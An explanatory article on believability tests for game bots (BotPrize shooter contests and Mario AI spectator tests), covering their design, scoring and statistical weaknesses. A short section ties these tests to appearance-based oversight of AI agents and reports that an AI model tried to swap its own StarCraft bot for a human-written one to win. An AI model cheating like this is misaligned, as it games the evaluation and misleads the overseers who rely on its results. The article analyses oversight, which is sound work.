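# Believability tests for game bots and what they show about judging AI agents by their behavior

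## What a believability test measures

A believability test is an experiment in which people judge whether a person or a program is controlling a character in a video game. The program, called a bot, takes the place of a human player and has the same rules and roughly the same moves. Since about 2000, researchers have run these tests most often on shooters, in which players hunt one another through a three-dimensional arena, though some have used games as simple as *Pong*.

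*The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (Tencé, Buche and colleagues, 2010) describes a bot's operation as a loop. The program takes in information about its surroundings, picks an action by a rule or a learned model, carries it out and starts again. In *Unreal Tournament 2004*, the shooter used in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009), a person looks at a screen and listens to sound effects, while a bot receives messages, for example that another player has come into view, a shot has hit or the character has bumped into a wall. The bot sends back commands to turn, run, jump or fire. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) notes that bots in that game often pick up items without looking at them. This is presumably because a program that already has an item's coordinates doesn't need to look.

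Not every computer-controlled character is a bot in this sense, because some were never meant to pass for people. In *Assessing Believability*, Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues give the example of the most common creatures in *Super Mario Bros*, which walk along a platform at constant speed and turn round or drop off when they reach the end.

### Why designers wanted bots that pass for people

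Multiplayer games use bots when too few people are available to play at a given hour or skill level, but a bad bot can spoil the game. Hingston described two kinds of bad bot. One plays so well that facing it is just frustrating. The other plays so predictably that opponents can keep beating it with the same trick, which a human would have caught on to. Hingston attributed both problems to the bot not appearing human.

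That diagnosis is open to doubt, since a bot could be beatable and varied and still be nothing like a person. The better argument for humanlike bots is based on what players get from human opponents. Togelius and colleagues mention the belief that humans are less predictable than computers, the knowledge that a win or a loss will please or disappoint somebody, and the sense of having company. A sufficiently varied program could supply the unpredictability. The other two depend on the player believing that someone is there, so a designer who wants them has to provide either a person or a bot that passes for one. Togelius and colleagues knew of no clear evidence that humanlike characters make a game more appealing, though many designers assumed they do.

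Large commercial games now routinely use disguised bots. *Games that try to sneak bots into multiplayer matches are automatically trash*, an angry opinion piece in PC Gamer, names *Marvel Rivals*, *PUBG* and *Fortnite* as games that mix bots with real-sounding names into matches among people. Some bots in *Marvel Rivals* even carried the names of players' friends, and PC Gamer's *'I kept trying to talk to them'* takes its title from a player who was fooled. Publishers have reasons to use bots. *Gaming against AI could make you more confident with real teammates* (Pal, 2026) reported research in which AI opponents raised playtime by 50 percent and led more people to team up with friends. In effect, these companies are running believability tests on their customers, but nobody records whether players took the bots for people.

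### Turing's game and Hingston's version

Believability tests for game bots are modeled on the imitation game, a parlor game that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, exchanges typewritten questions and answers with both, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

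Hingston adapted the idea to video games. A bot passes if someone playing with it cannot tell, "solely from the conduct of the game", whether it is a human player or a bot. In practice, a judge, a bot and a human called the confederate all play at once. The confederate only tries to win the match, whereas the woman in Turing's version tries to help the interrogator answer correctly. Hingston switched off the in-game chat because conversation would have given the bots away at once and turned the test into a contest of chatbots. The judge therefore has only movement, aim, timing and tactics to go on.

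If a chatbot passed Turing's test by fooling its interrogators, some people would presumably take that as evidence of intelligence. Hingston wrote that "we would make no such claim" about a game bot that fooled its judges, because both tests measure the ability to appear human, and being intelligent is only one way to do that. For example, ELIZA, a 1960s chat program, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed.

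The philosopher Ned Block objected to Turing's test on the grounds that whether a machine thinks depends on how it processes information inside, which a conversation may not reveal. Hingston could accept this and still defend the test for bots, because the internal mechanism doesn't matter there and no method that works in practice counts as cheating. One bot may plan its route while another replays movements recorded from human players, and if the judges find them equally convincing, they get the same result. The result therefore doesn't show which kind of bot the judges were watching.

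### The terms of a test

"Believable" has two senses in this field, and a character can be believable in one sense but not the other. Togelius and colleagues use "player believability" to mean that an observer believes a human is controlling the character, and "character believability" to mean that an observer accepts the character itself as a living being with a mind of its own. Animators have long aimed at character believability, which the Disney artists Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston called the illusion of life. When judging player believability, an observer knows that Mario, for example, is a drawing and asks only whether a human is controlling him, so the quality of the drawing hardly matters.

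Behavior can make a character less believable while suggesting that a human controls it. Świechowski and Ślęzak give an example from *Diablo*, a fantasy game in which a character can carry an item that leaves a trail of ice on the ground. Players may run about in patterns to draw shapes with the ice. No warrior in mortal danger would do that, so it ruins the character's believability, but it is excellent evidence of a human player because drawing shapes doesn't help a program built to play well. Tencé and colleagues warn of the reverse case, in which a character gives the illusion of life but players may still dismiss it as a program.

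Most tests of player believability produce what one can call a humanness score, the share of judgments in which a player, human or bot, was called human. Interpreting that score requires a human baseline, the score that real humans get in the same test. At the 2012 BotPrize, the annual contest that grew out of Hingston's test, the two winning bots scored 52 percent, well above the human players' average of 40 percent reported in UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012). Turing's formulation had a baseline built in, since Turing asked whether the interrogator would err as often with the machine as with the man. Game tests need one because judges don't have to call half the players human. In Hingston's first contest, they could call both opponents human, or both bots. A judge who suspects everybody lowers the scores of people and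 bots alike, so a low score can reflect the judges' general leaning as well as any skill at telling the two apart.

The judges' position also varies. In first-person assessment the judge plays in the same game as the player being judged, while in third-person assessment the judge only watches, usually on video. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (2021) compares eleven earlier tests, of which seven used spectators as judges, three used players and one used both. A judge in the game can provoke an opponent to see how it reacts, but may change the game by doing so. A spectator can concentrate fully on judging but cannot influence the play. Researchers disagree about which position gives the fairer verdict. Some games, such as *Tetris*, allow only third-person assessment because the judge cannot meet an opponent inside the game.

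### Three questions about one pause

Judges in a believability test are asked only whether a human controls the character. Observers easily move from that question to asking whether the character's behavior looks intended and whether it is pursuing the goal we want.

These questions need different evidence. The organizers know who controls each character. In Hingston's contest, every player appeared under a random name, but the server kept a list of who was who, so Hingston could later mark each verdict right or wrong. Whether behavior looks intended is a fact about observers, so it has to be found out by asking them. They report perceived intent, the goal or plan that an observer reads into behavior whether or not the agent has it. Whether the agent is pursuing the goal we want depends on what is driving the agent and on what we want, and neither the server's list nor a poll of the spectators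 contains that information.

Suppose a character in a shooter is assigned to guard a door. It runs down a corridor, stops for two seconds at the corner before the door, and goes on. What caused the pause?

When a game character pauses by a door, a person may be controlling it and listening for footsteps. Judges do read pauses that way. Hingston lists one judge's comment that the player "would stand back and watch what I did" among the signs of a human player. But the person may instead have stopped to admire the scenery, as Świechowski and Ślęzak observe that people do when they explore a city in a role-playing game, and may then wander off. In that case a person is controlling the character but isn't guarding the door, even though the pause looked like caution.

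For two seconds, a bot stuck on a wall looks the same as a careful player standing still. Bots commonly got stuck, and the judges in Hingston's contest complained of bots caught in corners. *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, lists standing still among the conditions that trigger their bot's routine for getting unstuck.

Alternatively, the programmers may have added the pause to make the character look human. A student team from Prague gave its bot in Hingston's contest a small chance of stopping mid-fight, which made it easier to hit and, the team hoped, more like a person. Togelius and colleagues suggested something similar for programs that play Mario, a probability of "stopping to think" every now and then, though no thinking would take place during the stop. A bot with such a pause may still walk on and guard the door perfectly well. In that case, no human is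 in control, the pause looks intended but serves no purpose in the game, and the character is doing exactly what we wanted.

Longer observation resolves some of these cases. A bot still facing the wall after twenty seconds no longer looks careful, and a judge inside the game can fire a shot past the corner to see whether the character reacts. Other differences are harder to detect. Turing remarked that one cannot normally tell from observing a machine whether it contains a random element, because a machine that based its choices on the digits of π would produce a similar effect. So a spectator who correctly identifies a bot may still not know whether its pauses come from a random choice or a calculation. Observers do not usually suspend judgment on such points. Tencé and colleagues cite the Eliza effect, named after the chat program, in which people tend to see complex thinking where there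 is none unless the agent actively destroys the illusion.

### Where the goal matters more than the look

Game designers can often accept this. Hingston reports a talk by the programmer Jason Hutchens, who argued that when developers need a character to look clever, the appearance is enough, and they are happy to cheat to get it. A player who enjoyed being stalked by an opponent that seemed cunning has lost nothing if a timer produced the behavior.

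Even in games, the goal programmers write down can differ from the one they want. Schrum told UT Austin News that a bot whose only goal is to eliminate its enemies will evolve toward perfect aim. The team wanted an opponent that was good within human limits, so it made the bot's accuracy fall with distance and rapid movement. The designers easily spotted this mismatch because inhuman aim is visible on screen.

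The stakes are different for AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks for people over many steps, such as writing a piece of software, running it and repairing it. An agent that only looks as if it is doing its task has failed. Yet much of the supervision of these agents is appearance-based oversight, which relies only on what people can watch or read, namely the agent's actions, its results and its own account of them. The supervisor is then like a judge in a believability test, except that no organizer has a list of the right answers.

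In an October 2026 contest for the strategy game *StarCraft*, bots written by AI models played against bots written by humans. Kicevski (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* that OpenAI's model struggled in a match on October 2 and then tried to swap its own bot for a human-written one. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, treats the attempt as cheating. If the swap had succeeded, a spectator at a later match could have correctly said that no human was at the controls and that the bot seemed determined to win. Neither answer would have revealed that the contest was no longer comparing AI-written bots with human-written ones.

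The press coverage also includes an example of perceived intent. The title of Kotzer (2026), *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, attributes a motive to the model. Frustration is one possible explanation for why the model tried to swap in a stronger program after a bad match. But a system with no feelings about losing could have done the same thing if it was set to find whatever would win and had a stronger program within reach.

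## The BotPrize shooter competition, 2008 to 2014

The BotPrize ran every year from 2008 to 2012 and once more in 2014, always in *Unreal Tournament 2004*. In the first two years, judges rated every human player as more human than every bot. In 2012 two bots scored above the average for human players, and the press called them more human than humans. By then the rules had changed several times, and each winning score was based on about 25 verdicts.

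### One judge, one human and one bot

Five judges, five human players and five bots took part in the 2008 final. In each of five rounds, every judge played a ten-minute free-for-all against one human and one bot, so by the end each judge had met all ten. Hingston cut weapon damage to a fifth of normal, which gave the judges more time to observe an opponent before one of the characters was killed. All the characters had the same body. Hingston also chose a map that the bots' programmers were unlikely to know and removed the hints the game normally sends bots, such as good places for an ambush, because a human newcomer would have to discover those by playing.

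The human players were computer science students who described themselves as moderately skilled and played for $150 and a trophy. Four of the five judges were also keen players. The fifth, the AI researcher David Fogel, said he was bad at the game.

After each round, the judge graded both opponents on a scale that Hingston numbered from 0 to 4. Grades 0 to 3 described bots of increasing humanlikeness, and 4 meant that the player was human. To win the main prize of A$7,000, a bot needed a 4 from four of the five judges. Hingston conceded that 80 percent might look strict but argued that it allowed for some mistakes, since a real person could score 100 percent in the BotPrize. Judges could grade both opponents as human, whereas judges in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, have to name one of two partners as the human, so a real person who entered as a contestant could expect to win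 only half the time.

No bot passed the test. The humans' average grades ranged from 2.8 to 4.0 and the bots' from 0.4 to 2.4, so every human outscored every bot, which Hingston found reassuring about both the method and the judges. But the lowest-scoring human beat the best bot, the Prague students' AMIS, by only two points in total across five grades. Two of the five humans also failed the test, each convincing only two judges, as many as AMIS did. If only the top grade counts as a verdict of "human", the judges called the humans human in 17 of 25 verdicts (68 percent) and the bots human in 5 of 25 (20 percent).

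*A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) reports that the 2009 contest went much the same way. Each bot fooled one judge, and every human again averaged higher than every bot. The main change was a set of altered weapons whose effects the competitors didn't know in advance. One froze its victim to the floor for 30 seconds, which helped only players who realized the victim couldn't dodge and switched to an ordinary gun. Humans adapted easily. The winning bot, sqlitebot, kept a database of places where fights had broken out so it could return to them.

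Dicken, a judge in 2009, criticized the format in *A Turing Test for Bots* (2011). Every match contained exactly one bot, so judges were working out which opponent was the bot rather than rating how human each one seemed. A judge in 2008 had the same problem, as he knew which player was the bot but couldn't decide how to grade it. Dicken also complained that each judge met each bot only once, with a different human each time, which left no baseline. This overstates the problem a little, since judges graded the humans too. But a judge may well grade a dull bot lower next to a brilliant human than next to a clumsy one, and five rounds are too few to average out that effect.

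### What the judges went by

Hingston sorted the judges' written comments from 2008 by whether they had led to the right verdict. The sorting was subjective, and there were too few comments for proper statistics. Whenever a judge noted that a player lacked some ordinary behavior, did something stupid or wasn't aggressive enough, the player was a bot. One bot never dodged. A bug from last-minute tuning made another jump up and down on the spot so much that onlookers called it "the hoppy bot". When a judge noted that a player was aggressive, used sound tactics or adapted to the opponent, the player was nearly always human. A judge wrote "Learn where I like to go and beat me there" about one of the students.

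Judges could test for adaptation as well as wait to see it. One judge found a trick, specific to the map, for escaping the bots. The human players worked out what the judge was doing and found a way to counter it.

The judges did worse when they went by skill, predictability or movement that looked mechanical. They expected bots to be poor at tactics but excellent at anything that needs timing and aim, so they suspected good players. One student "seemed too fast and perfect", and another ran "in perfect circles" around a judge. The programmers exploited this expectation by making their bots miss on purpose or act at random, which according to Hingston confused the judges more than anything else. Skill had little to do with how human a player seemed. A bot called ISC had the most kills of any player but came only eighth out of ten for humanness.

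After beating one of the bots, Fogel concluded that it couldn't be human because "any human should beat me". He was right, but by the same reasoning he would have mistaken a human beginner who lost to him for a bot.

Another judge mistook a human for a bot, though his reasoning was sensible. He had used a special move to turn invisible and noticed that one opponent kept tracking him, which a person shouldn't be able to do. The contest version of the game showed each player's name above the character, and Hingston thinks it probably kept doing so when the character was invisible, so the opponent, a student, could follow the name. The judge had observed the behavior correctly, but he didn't know what the other player could see, and he couldn't have learned that by watching the player.

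In their comments in 2009, judges and human players mentioned other signs of a bot, including a lack of planning, forgetting about opponents and stubbornness. Schrum, whose team won three years later, told UT Austin News that people with a grudge will chase an enemy even when it isn't in their interest, and that a bot can mimic this. A judge could therefore take stubborn pursuit as a sign of either a bot or a human.

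### The judging gun

The first two contests were laborious to run because they needed separate rooms, a timetable and a break after each round for the verdicts. For 2010, Hingston moved the judging into the game by giving every player a gun with two firing modes, one for bots and one for humans. Hitting a bot in bot mode killed it at once and earned 10 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary kill. Hitting a human in bot mode killed the shooter instead and cost 10 points. The human mode worked the other way round. Each player could use the gun only once on any given opponent, so players could not test an opponent with a random shot and then exploit the result. Both modes looked and sounded the same to bystanders.

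Every player, including the bots, was now a judge. *Botprize 2010*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, describes three one-hour sessions of four matches each. Each session included five competing bots, six or seven humans, and one or two of the game's stock bots.

The gun gave humans a reason to act like bots, because an opponent who was fooled and fired in bot mode died and lost 10 points. Togelius and colleagues report that one human player adopted a strategy to do well under the new rule and ranked as the least human player, below every bot. Some judges complained that the resulting contest was neither a real game nor a proper experiment.

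The published scores don't quite support the story. Schrum and colleagues list the lowest-scoring human at 35.5 percent, the stock bot at 35.4 percent, and the best competing bot, Conscious-Robots, at 31.8 percent. Arrabales and Muñoz, who built Conscious-Robots, give similar figures of around 35 percent for the lowest-scoring human and almost 32 percent for their bot. Togelius and colleagues may have had a single session or an early count in mind. The story is only slightly wrong, though, because the lowest-scoring human beat the stock bot by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

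The incentive was real, and it can lower the human baseline. If some people play like bots, or concentrate on judging and neglect the rest of the game, the humans' scores drop and the bots look better by comparison. There is a possible sign of this in the 2010 figures. The best human judge was right 78.6 percent of the time but had a humanness score of only 38.1 percent, while the two worst judges had the highest humanness scores, 80.0 and 59.1 percent. With seven human entries this could easily be chance, and the score of 80.0 percent came from just ten verdicts.

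A stock bot from 2004 beat every research entry, which is also embarrassing for the field. Neither the stock bot nor Conscious-Robots used the judging gun, and Schrum and colleagues concluded that a bot does better by not judging than by judging badly.

The organizers later reduced the gun's effect. By September 2011, Dicken was describing a version that only tagged an opponent as human or bot. Judges could change the tag during the match, so they could act on a first impression and correct it as they kept playing. The 2012 contest kept the tagging and awarded the grand prize to any bot tagged as human more than half the time. Hingston had originally set the standard at four judges out of five, which neither of the 2012 winners would have met, so Miikkulainen was wrong when he told UT Austin News that 50 percent had been the goal from the start.

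### MirrorBot and UT^2

Mihai Polceanu, then a doctoral student from Romania, created MirrorBot. *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots*, by Polceanu, Mora and colleagues, describes the bot as having two modes. Most of the time it runs in a default mode, moving around the map, collecting items and fighting. Bots usually travel between fixed points, and to hide this Polceanu had MirrorBot head for random spots around each point. When no enemy is in view, the bot looks toward the second point ahead on its route, so to an observer it seems to know where it is going and to expect the next corner.

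The other mode starts when MirrorBot meets a player who seems friendly, meaning one who hasn't shot at it with a weapon that can hurt it. The judging gun no longer did any damage, so a player who fired only that gun was ideal to copy, and was quite likely a judge. MirrorBot records the player's aim, steps, jumps, crouches, shots and choice of weapon, then plays them back while facing the player. It swaps forward and backward, so when the player advances, the bot retreats and the distance between them stays the same.

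Copying a player instantly would have looked mechanical. Messages between the bot and the game already arrived about 300 milliseconds late, and Polceanu added a further delay so that the total matched the time a person needs to take in what they see. *Optimising Humanness*, by Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva, who later worked on the code, gives the original settings. The extra delay was 115 milliseconds, and the bot spent at most 8.136 seconds imitating a player.

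For those eight seconds, the judge faces an opponent who seems to pay attention and respond to every move. Judges in 2008 had taken such responsiveness as a sign of a person. MirrorBot produces it without tracking what the judge is trying to do, and whatever looks human in the exchange comes from the judge. After losing in 2010, Schrum and colleagues noted that mimicking opponents might help. Polceanu's *MirrorBot* (2013) argues that it did, but the contest can't confirm this because MirrorBot never competed against a version of itself without mirroring.

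UT^2, built at the University of Texas at Austin, reached almost the same score by a different method. The bot has a ranked list of behaviors and carries out the highest-ranked one that fits the situation. In the version that Schrum and colleagues describe, getting unstuck ranks first, followed in order by picking up valuable items, judging, fighting and chasing. Exploring the map and observing other players rank last.

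In a fight, a small neural network chooses the bot's movements, such as advancing, retreating or sidestepping. The team evolved this network by letting many variants fight a stock bot on a small map and repeatedly altering the most successful ones. *UT^2* (Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, 2012) lists three measures of success: dealing damage, avoiding damage and not running into walls. None of these rewards looking human. The human-like behavior came from restrictions the team added, such as the limits on aim and a rule against backing into walls.

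Outside combat, UT^2 copied human movements. The team recorded people playing matches and wandering through the levels alone, then indexed the recordings by location. When the bot got stuck or began exploring, it looked up a recording made nearby and repeated the movements. The team let it bump into things, since people don't mind doing so. If the bot found no usable recording, it used ordinary route planning. In the team's own tests, the bot got stuck less often and for less time when it used the recordings.

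UT^2 also pretended to judge. It became more likely to fire the judging gun the longer it had interacted with a player and the less time was left. It chose its verdicts mostly at random, assuming that half the players were human.

### Testing "more human than human"

MirrorBot scored 52.2 percent in 2012 and UT^2 scored 51.9 percent. The next bot had 36.0 percent and the last of the six had 16.0 percent. The human players averaged 41.4 percent, which UT Austin News gave as 40. (Mora and colleagues mention 41.4 percent as the highest score of any human player in the early contests, but that can't be right, because one player scored 80 percent in 2010.)

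Popular Science's *Artificially Intelligent Gamer Bots Convince Judges They’re More Human Than Humans* (2012) set the tone of the coverage. GamesBeat's *How Unreal Tournament bots passed the Turing test* went further, claiming that the bots' score "exceeded any human contestant". UT Austin News claimed only that UT^2 had seemed more humanlike than half the humans. GamesBeat was almost certainly wrong, because the university's press office had no reason to play down its own team's victory.

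The score counts only how often judges said "human", so a bot could in principle score higher than real humans. An actor in a white coat might well be taken for a doctor more often than a real doctor in a T-shirt, without knowing more medicine. Gizmodo misread the score when it argued that real humans should have scored 100 percent, so bots that beat them would have to be more than 100 percent human, which is impossible. Whether these two bots did beat humans is a separate question.

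Schrum and colleagues report that UT^2's score came from 27 judgments and MirrorBot's from 23, so UT^2 was judged human 14 times and MirrorBot 12 times. Either bot would have fallen below 50 percent and missed the prize if one of its "human" verdicts had gone the other way.

With only 25 verdicts per bot, the winners' scores have a wide margin of error. If judges call a player human in a share p of n verdicts, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.10 for p = 0.52 and n = 25. The 95 percent margin is roughly twice that, or 20 percentage points either way. Each winner's long-run score could plausibly lie anywhere from 32 to 72 percent, a range that includes the human average of 41.4 percent. Pooling the two bots gives 26 "human" verdicts out of 50 and a range of 38 to 66 percent, which still includes the human average.

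The true uncertainty is probably larger. The formula treats every verdict as independent, but a small group of judges gave all of them, so one suspicious judge could lower several scores at once. The human average also has some error. The winners were the top two of six bots, so their scores probably reflect a little luck as well as skill.

Chance also affects some of the other comparisons. Schrum and colleagues call both winners "far beyond" the third-placed bot, but with about 25 verdicts each, a gap of 16 points could be luck. The 36-point gap between the winners and the last-placed bot is too large to be luck. Miikkulainen said that the result was "not a fluke". UT^2's win in a warm-up contest a month earlier and MirrorBot's first place among the bots again in 2014 give this some support. The two bots were evidently among the best of their time, but 50 verdicts are too few to establish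 that judges found them more human than people.

The judges' performance is at least as striking as the bots'. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores of the humans and the competing bots. The 2012 accuracy figure assumes that half the verdicts were about humans.

| Year | Humans' average score | Bots' average score | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 68% | 20% | 74% |
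| 2010 | 50% | 22% | 64% |
| 2012 | 41% | 34% | 54% |

By 2012 the judges were doing little better than chance. The gap between humans' and bots' scores had shrunk from 48 points to 7, which Schrum and colleagues describe as gradually closing, but about two thirds of the change came from humans' scores falling. Schrum and colleagues remarked about the contests up to 2011, "Humans are not very human either!" The bots had improved, but the judges had also become much less willing to call any player human. The new rules may explain part of this reluctance, as may the better bots, which gave judges good reason to doubt everyone. Too many things changed at once between contests to tell how much each contributed.

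### The same players in the game and on video

After a year without a contest, the organizers added a second panel of judges in 2014. Conscious Entities' *The bots are back in town* (2014) describes the arrangement. Players still judged one another with the gun, and afterwards a crowd of online volunteers judged selected videos of the matches. According to Mora and colleagues, the final score was the plain average of the two results. These are the scores that Polceanu and colleagues list:

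| Player | Human or bot | In the game | On video | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenija | human | 17.1% | 82.4% | 49.7% |
| MirrorBot | bot | 20.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Player | human | 19.3% | 63.2% | 41.2% |
| tmchojo | human | 17.8% | 64.7% | 41.2% |
| NizorBot | bot | 11.8% | 70.6% | 41.2% |
| BotTracker | bot | 20.1% | 59.1% | 39.6% |
| CCBot | bot | 6.2% | 70.6% | 38.4% |
| Juan CVC | human | 12.4% | 61.9% | 37.1% |
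| OvGUBot | bot | 10.5% | 60.9% | 35.7% |
| ADANN | bot | 8.4% | 47.6% | 28.0% |

Humans averaged 16.6 percent when players judged them in the game and 68.0 percent when spectators judged them on video, while bots averaged 12.8 and 63.6 percent. Switching from players to spectators raised both averages by about 50 points but left humans roughly 4 points ahead. These scores don't show whether spectators are better judges, a question that a *Super Mario* contest addressed more directly.

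The overall ranking averaged the in-game and video scores, but the video scores largely decided it because they were much more spread out. Xenija, the overall leader, came fifth on in-game scores, where MirrorBot and BotTracker both beat all four humans.

NizorBot, the second-best bot, grew out of a program that encoded an expert player's habits in a large set of rules. Its makers used evolution to tune 26 settings, such as which weapon to prefer and how much health to risk, by having each candidate fight a stock bot at the highest difficulty. Periodically, an expert watched a video of the best candidate and marked the traits that looked most human. The program then froze the settings for those traits and kept evolving the rest. Consistent with this use of an expert spectator, NizorBot did well with spectators but slightly worse than the average bot with the people it played against. MirrorBot,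 which responds to the person in front of it, had the highest in-game score of anyone. Both patterns could be chance in such a small contest, but they are what one would expect if each bot had been adapted to a particular kind of judge.

Polceanu and colleagues used the 2014 results to argue against the fixed threshold of 50 percent. None of the four humans reached it, and two humans had been well below it in 2012, so the rule would classify all of them as bots. Whether a player reaches the threshold also depends on the playing conditions. One of the 2014 maps had low gravity, and players spent most of their time gliding through the air, which made even the humans look like bots. Polceanu and colleagues conclude that a bot's score should be read relative to the humans' scores under the same conditions.

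The table supports Polceanu and colleagues even more strongly than they say. Five of the six bots would have passed the 50 percent mark on video scores alone, and no human or bot would have passed it on in-game scores alone. They have a stake in this, because they include the makers of MirrorBot and NizorBot, and a relative standard suits both bots. But their argument still holds, because a threshold that no human reaches can't separate humans from bots.

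A relative standard needs a well-measured human baseline, which the 2014 contest lacked. The video percentages are consistent with 15 to 23 verdicts per player, which again means a margin of error of about 20 points or more. NizorBot finished behind two humans by less than a twentieth of a percentage point, a gap far too small to justify saying that they passed and it failed.

Mora and colleagues later ran a larger test on video, showing 61 volunteers seven 20-second clips. Each bot appeared in two clips. This time NizorBot beat MirrorBot, 46.7 percent to 38.5. With only two short clips per bot, the scores may depend more on which clips were chosen than on the bots. Mora and colleagues also gave no score for the humans in the clips, so we cannot tell whether 46.7 percent was a good result.

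## Spectators judging Super Mario play

The Mario AI Championship was a series of contests for bots that play *Infinite Mario Bros*, Markus Persson's clone of *Super Mario Bros*. The player uses five buttons to move Mario from the left end of a level to the right, jumping over gaps, avoiding or stomping on enemies and collecting coins. In 2010 and 2012 the organizers also had spectators judge which players looked human. The game has only one player, so judges could not have played alongside the bots, but the organizers thought watching was the better method anyway.

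### Why watch instead of play?

Togelius and colleagues argued that judges who also play have less attention and memory left for judging, and that their own moves affect how the other player behaves. Spectators avoid both problems and answer only after play ends.

They mention Garry Kasparov as a warning about judging while playing. He lost a chess match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997 and complained that it had played in a suspiciously human way. This is weak evidence because Kasparov had a lot at stake, and a spectator who had bet on the match might have been just as unreliable.

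Togelius and colleagues concede that a spectator gets only a "quasi-experience" of the game. More seriously, a spectator cannot test how a player responds, as one BotPrize judge did by trying a trick on the other players.

The best measurement of how much probing helps a judge comes from text chat. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had students question a human or a chatbot for up to five minutes, then had 50 other students each read 50 of the transcripts. The questioners correctly told humans from chatbots 64 percent of the time and the readers 60 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study by the same group found a gap of 16 points, but it drew its questioners and readers from different populations.

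Mario spectators probably lose more than the readers did. The readers couldn't choose the questions, but someone else had asked some, whereas in a Mario video only the level tests the player.

Togelius and colleagues hypothesized that spectators are better judges than players. The Mario tests couldn't check this because all their judges were spectators. The 2014 BotPrize had both spectators and players as judges, but it didn't settle the question.

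### Sixty spectators at the Asia Game Show

In December 2010, the organizers showed an audience at the Asia Game Show in Hong Kong 20- to 30-second videos of six players on a short level. After each video, 60 spectators voted "computer", "human" or "not decided". One player was a fairly skilled human who didn't explore much. The other five were bots, none built to look human. The organizers had taken them from the contest for the best play and from their own experiments.

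| Player | "Human" votes | "Computer" votes | Not decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 22 | 32 | 6 |
| REALM | 17 | 30 | 13 |
| Erek Speed's bot | 9 | 41 | 10 |
| A* agent | 6 | 46 | 8 |
| Forward agent | 6 | 48 | 6 |
| Forward jumping agent | 0 | 54 | 6 |

(The chapter's text gives REALM only 20 "computer" votes, but that must be a slip, since the row would then add up to 50.)

Robin Baumgarten's A* agent had won the 2009 contest by clearing every level. A* is a standard method for finding the best route to a goal. At each step, the bot simulates where Mario and his enemies would end up after each possible action and picks the most promising path. Togelius, Shaker and colleagues report in *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012* that it always ran and always jumped off a platform at the last pixel. A video of it drew about a million views, largely because no person plays like that.

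REALM, by Slawomir Bojarski and Clare Bates Congdon, also uses A*, but only to work out which buttons to press. A set of rules first chooses a plan, such as attacking an enemy, evading one or fetching a power-up. REALM therefore moves in both directions and starts its jumps before it reaches the edge of a gap. REALM got almost three times as many "human" votes as the A* agent.

The human led REALM by five votes, or 37 percent to 28. With 60 voters, the standard error of that difference is between 8 and 9 points, so the test can't show a real difference between them. The A* agent's 10 percent is clearly lower than the human's score.

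More than half the audience took the human for a computer, although the audience as a whole voted "human" about as often as it should have. Of 360 votes, 60 were "human", or one in six, which is also the share of humans among the players. But only 22 of those 60 votes went to the right player. A spectator who voted "computer" every time would have judged five out of six players correctly.

Togelius and colleagues suggest that the human's skill may have misled people. They also offer reasons why two bots at opposite ends of the skill range each got six votes. The forward agent just runs, and jumps when something is in the way, which is how many average players get through a platform game, while the A* agent resembles a few extremely good players. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the vote. With only one human player to watch, the spectators could equally have been misled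 by his lack of curiosity.

### Three bots built to look human

For the 2012 test, competitors submitted bots designed to pass for people. In *The Turing Test Track of the 2012 Mario AI Championship*, Shaker, Togelius and colleagues recorded a novice human, an expert human and three of these bots playing three levels of increasing difficulty. The 73 judges came from the audience of a game AI conference and from social media. Each judge watched two pairs of videos, each video about a minute long on average, and said which player in each pair seemed more humanlike and which seemed more expert. Judges could also answer "both equally" or "none of them".

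The winning bot, VLS, treats the level as a field of attractions and repulsions. Coins, mushrooms and the right-hand side of the screen attract Mario, while enemies, gaps and dead ends repel him. In every frame, the bot calculates where each possible move would take Mario and chooses the move that leads to the most attractive position. It doesn't plan further ahead.

Its makers, Likith Poovanna, Vinay Ethiraj and Stefan Johansson, first set the strength of each attraction by hand, then adjusted it with help from human viewers. They recorded five people playing and asked those five to pick the two recordings that looked most human. Since all five recordings were of humans, this step favored people whose play matched the group's idea of how a human plays. The two people chosen then played more levels.

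Next, 30 viewers each watched one game by the bot and one by a human and rated, on an 11-step scale, which player was better at seven things, such as collecting coins or crossing gaps. The makers averaged the ratings for each item into a number *a* between 0 and 1 and changed the corresponding setting by the rule

new value = old value / 2*a*

A rating of 0.5 meant that viewers saw no difference, and the setting stayed the same. The distance that VLS keeps from a gap changed the most, from 0.3 to 0.587 in the bot's units. That implies a rating of about 0.26, so the viewers had evidently found the human much better at gaps. In a second round of viewing, the only difference still significant was that VLS was better at jumping onto platforms. The 30 viewers never rated how human the bot looked. The tuning made VLS about as good as two particular people at seven parts of the game, which was enough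 for it to win.

TomAgent, by Tom Schumann and Marcus Gallagher, compares Mario's surroundings with a stored set of views and performs the actions saved for the closest match. Its makers added occasional pauses and a small chance of jumping too early, too late or to the wrong height, to keep it from playing perfectly. The third bot, WSU-M-C, by Robert Reynolds and Leonard Heether, is a neural network trained mainly to finish levels.

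### Working out the score

Random pairing meant that some players appeared more often than others, so Shaker and colleagues divided the number of times judges picked a player as more humanlike by its number of appearances. They then divided that rate by the sum of all five players' rates:

score = (picks / appearances) / (sum of picks / appearances over all players)

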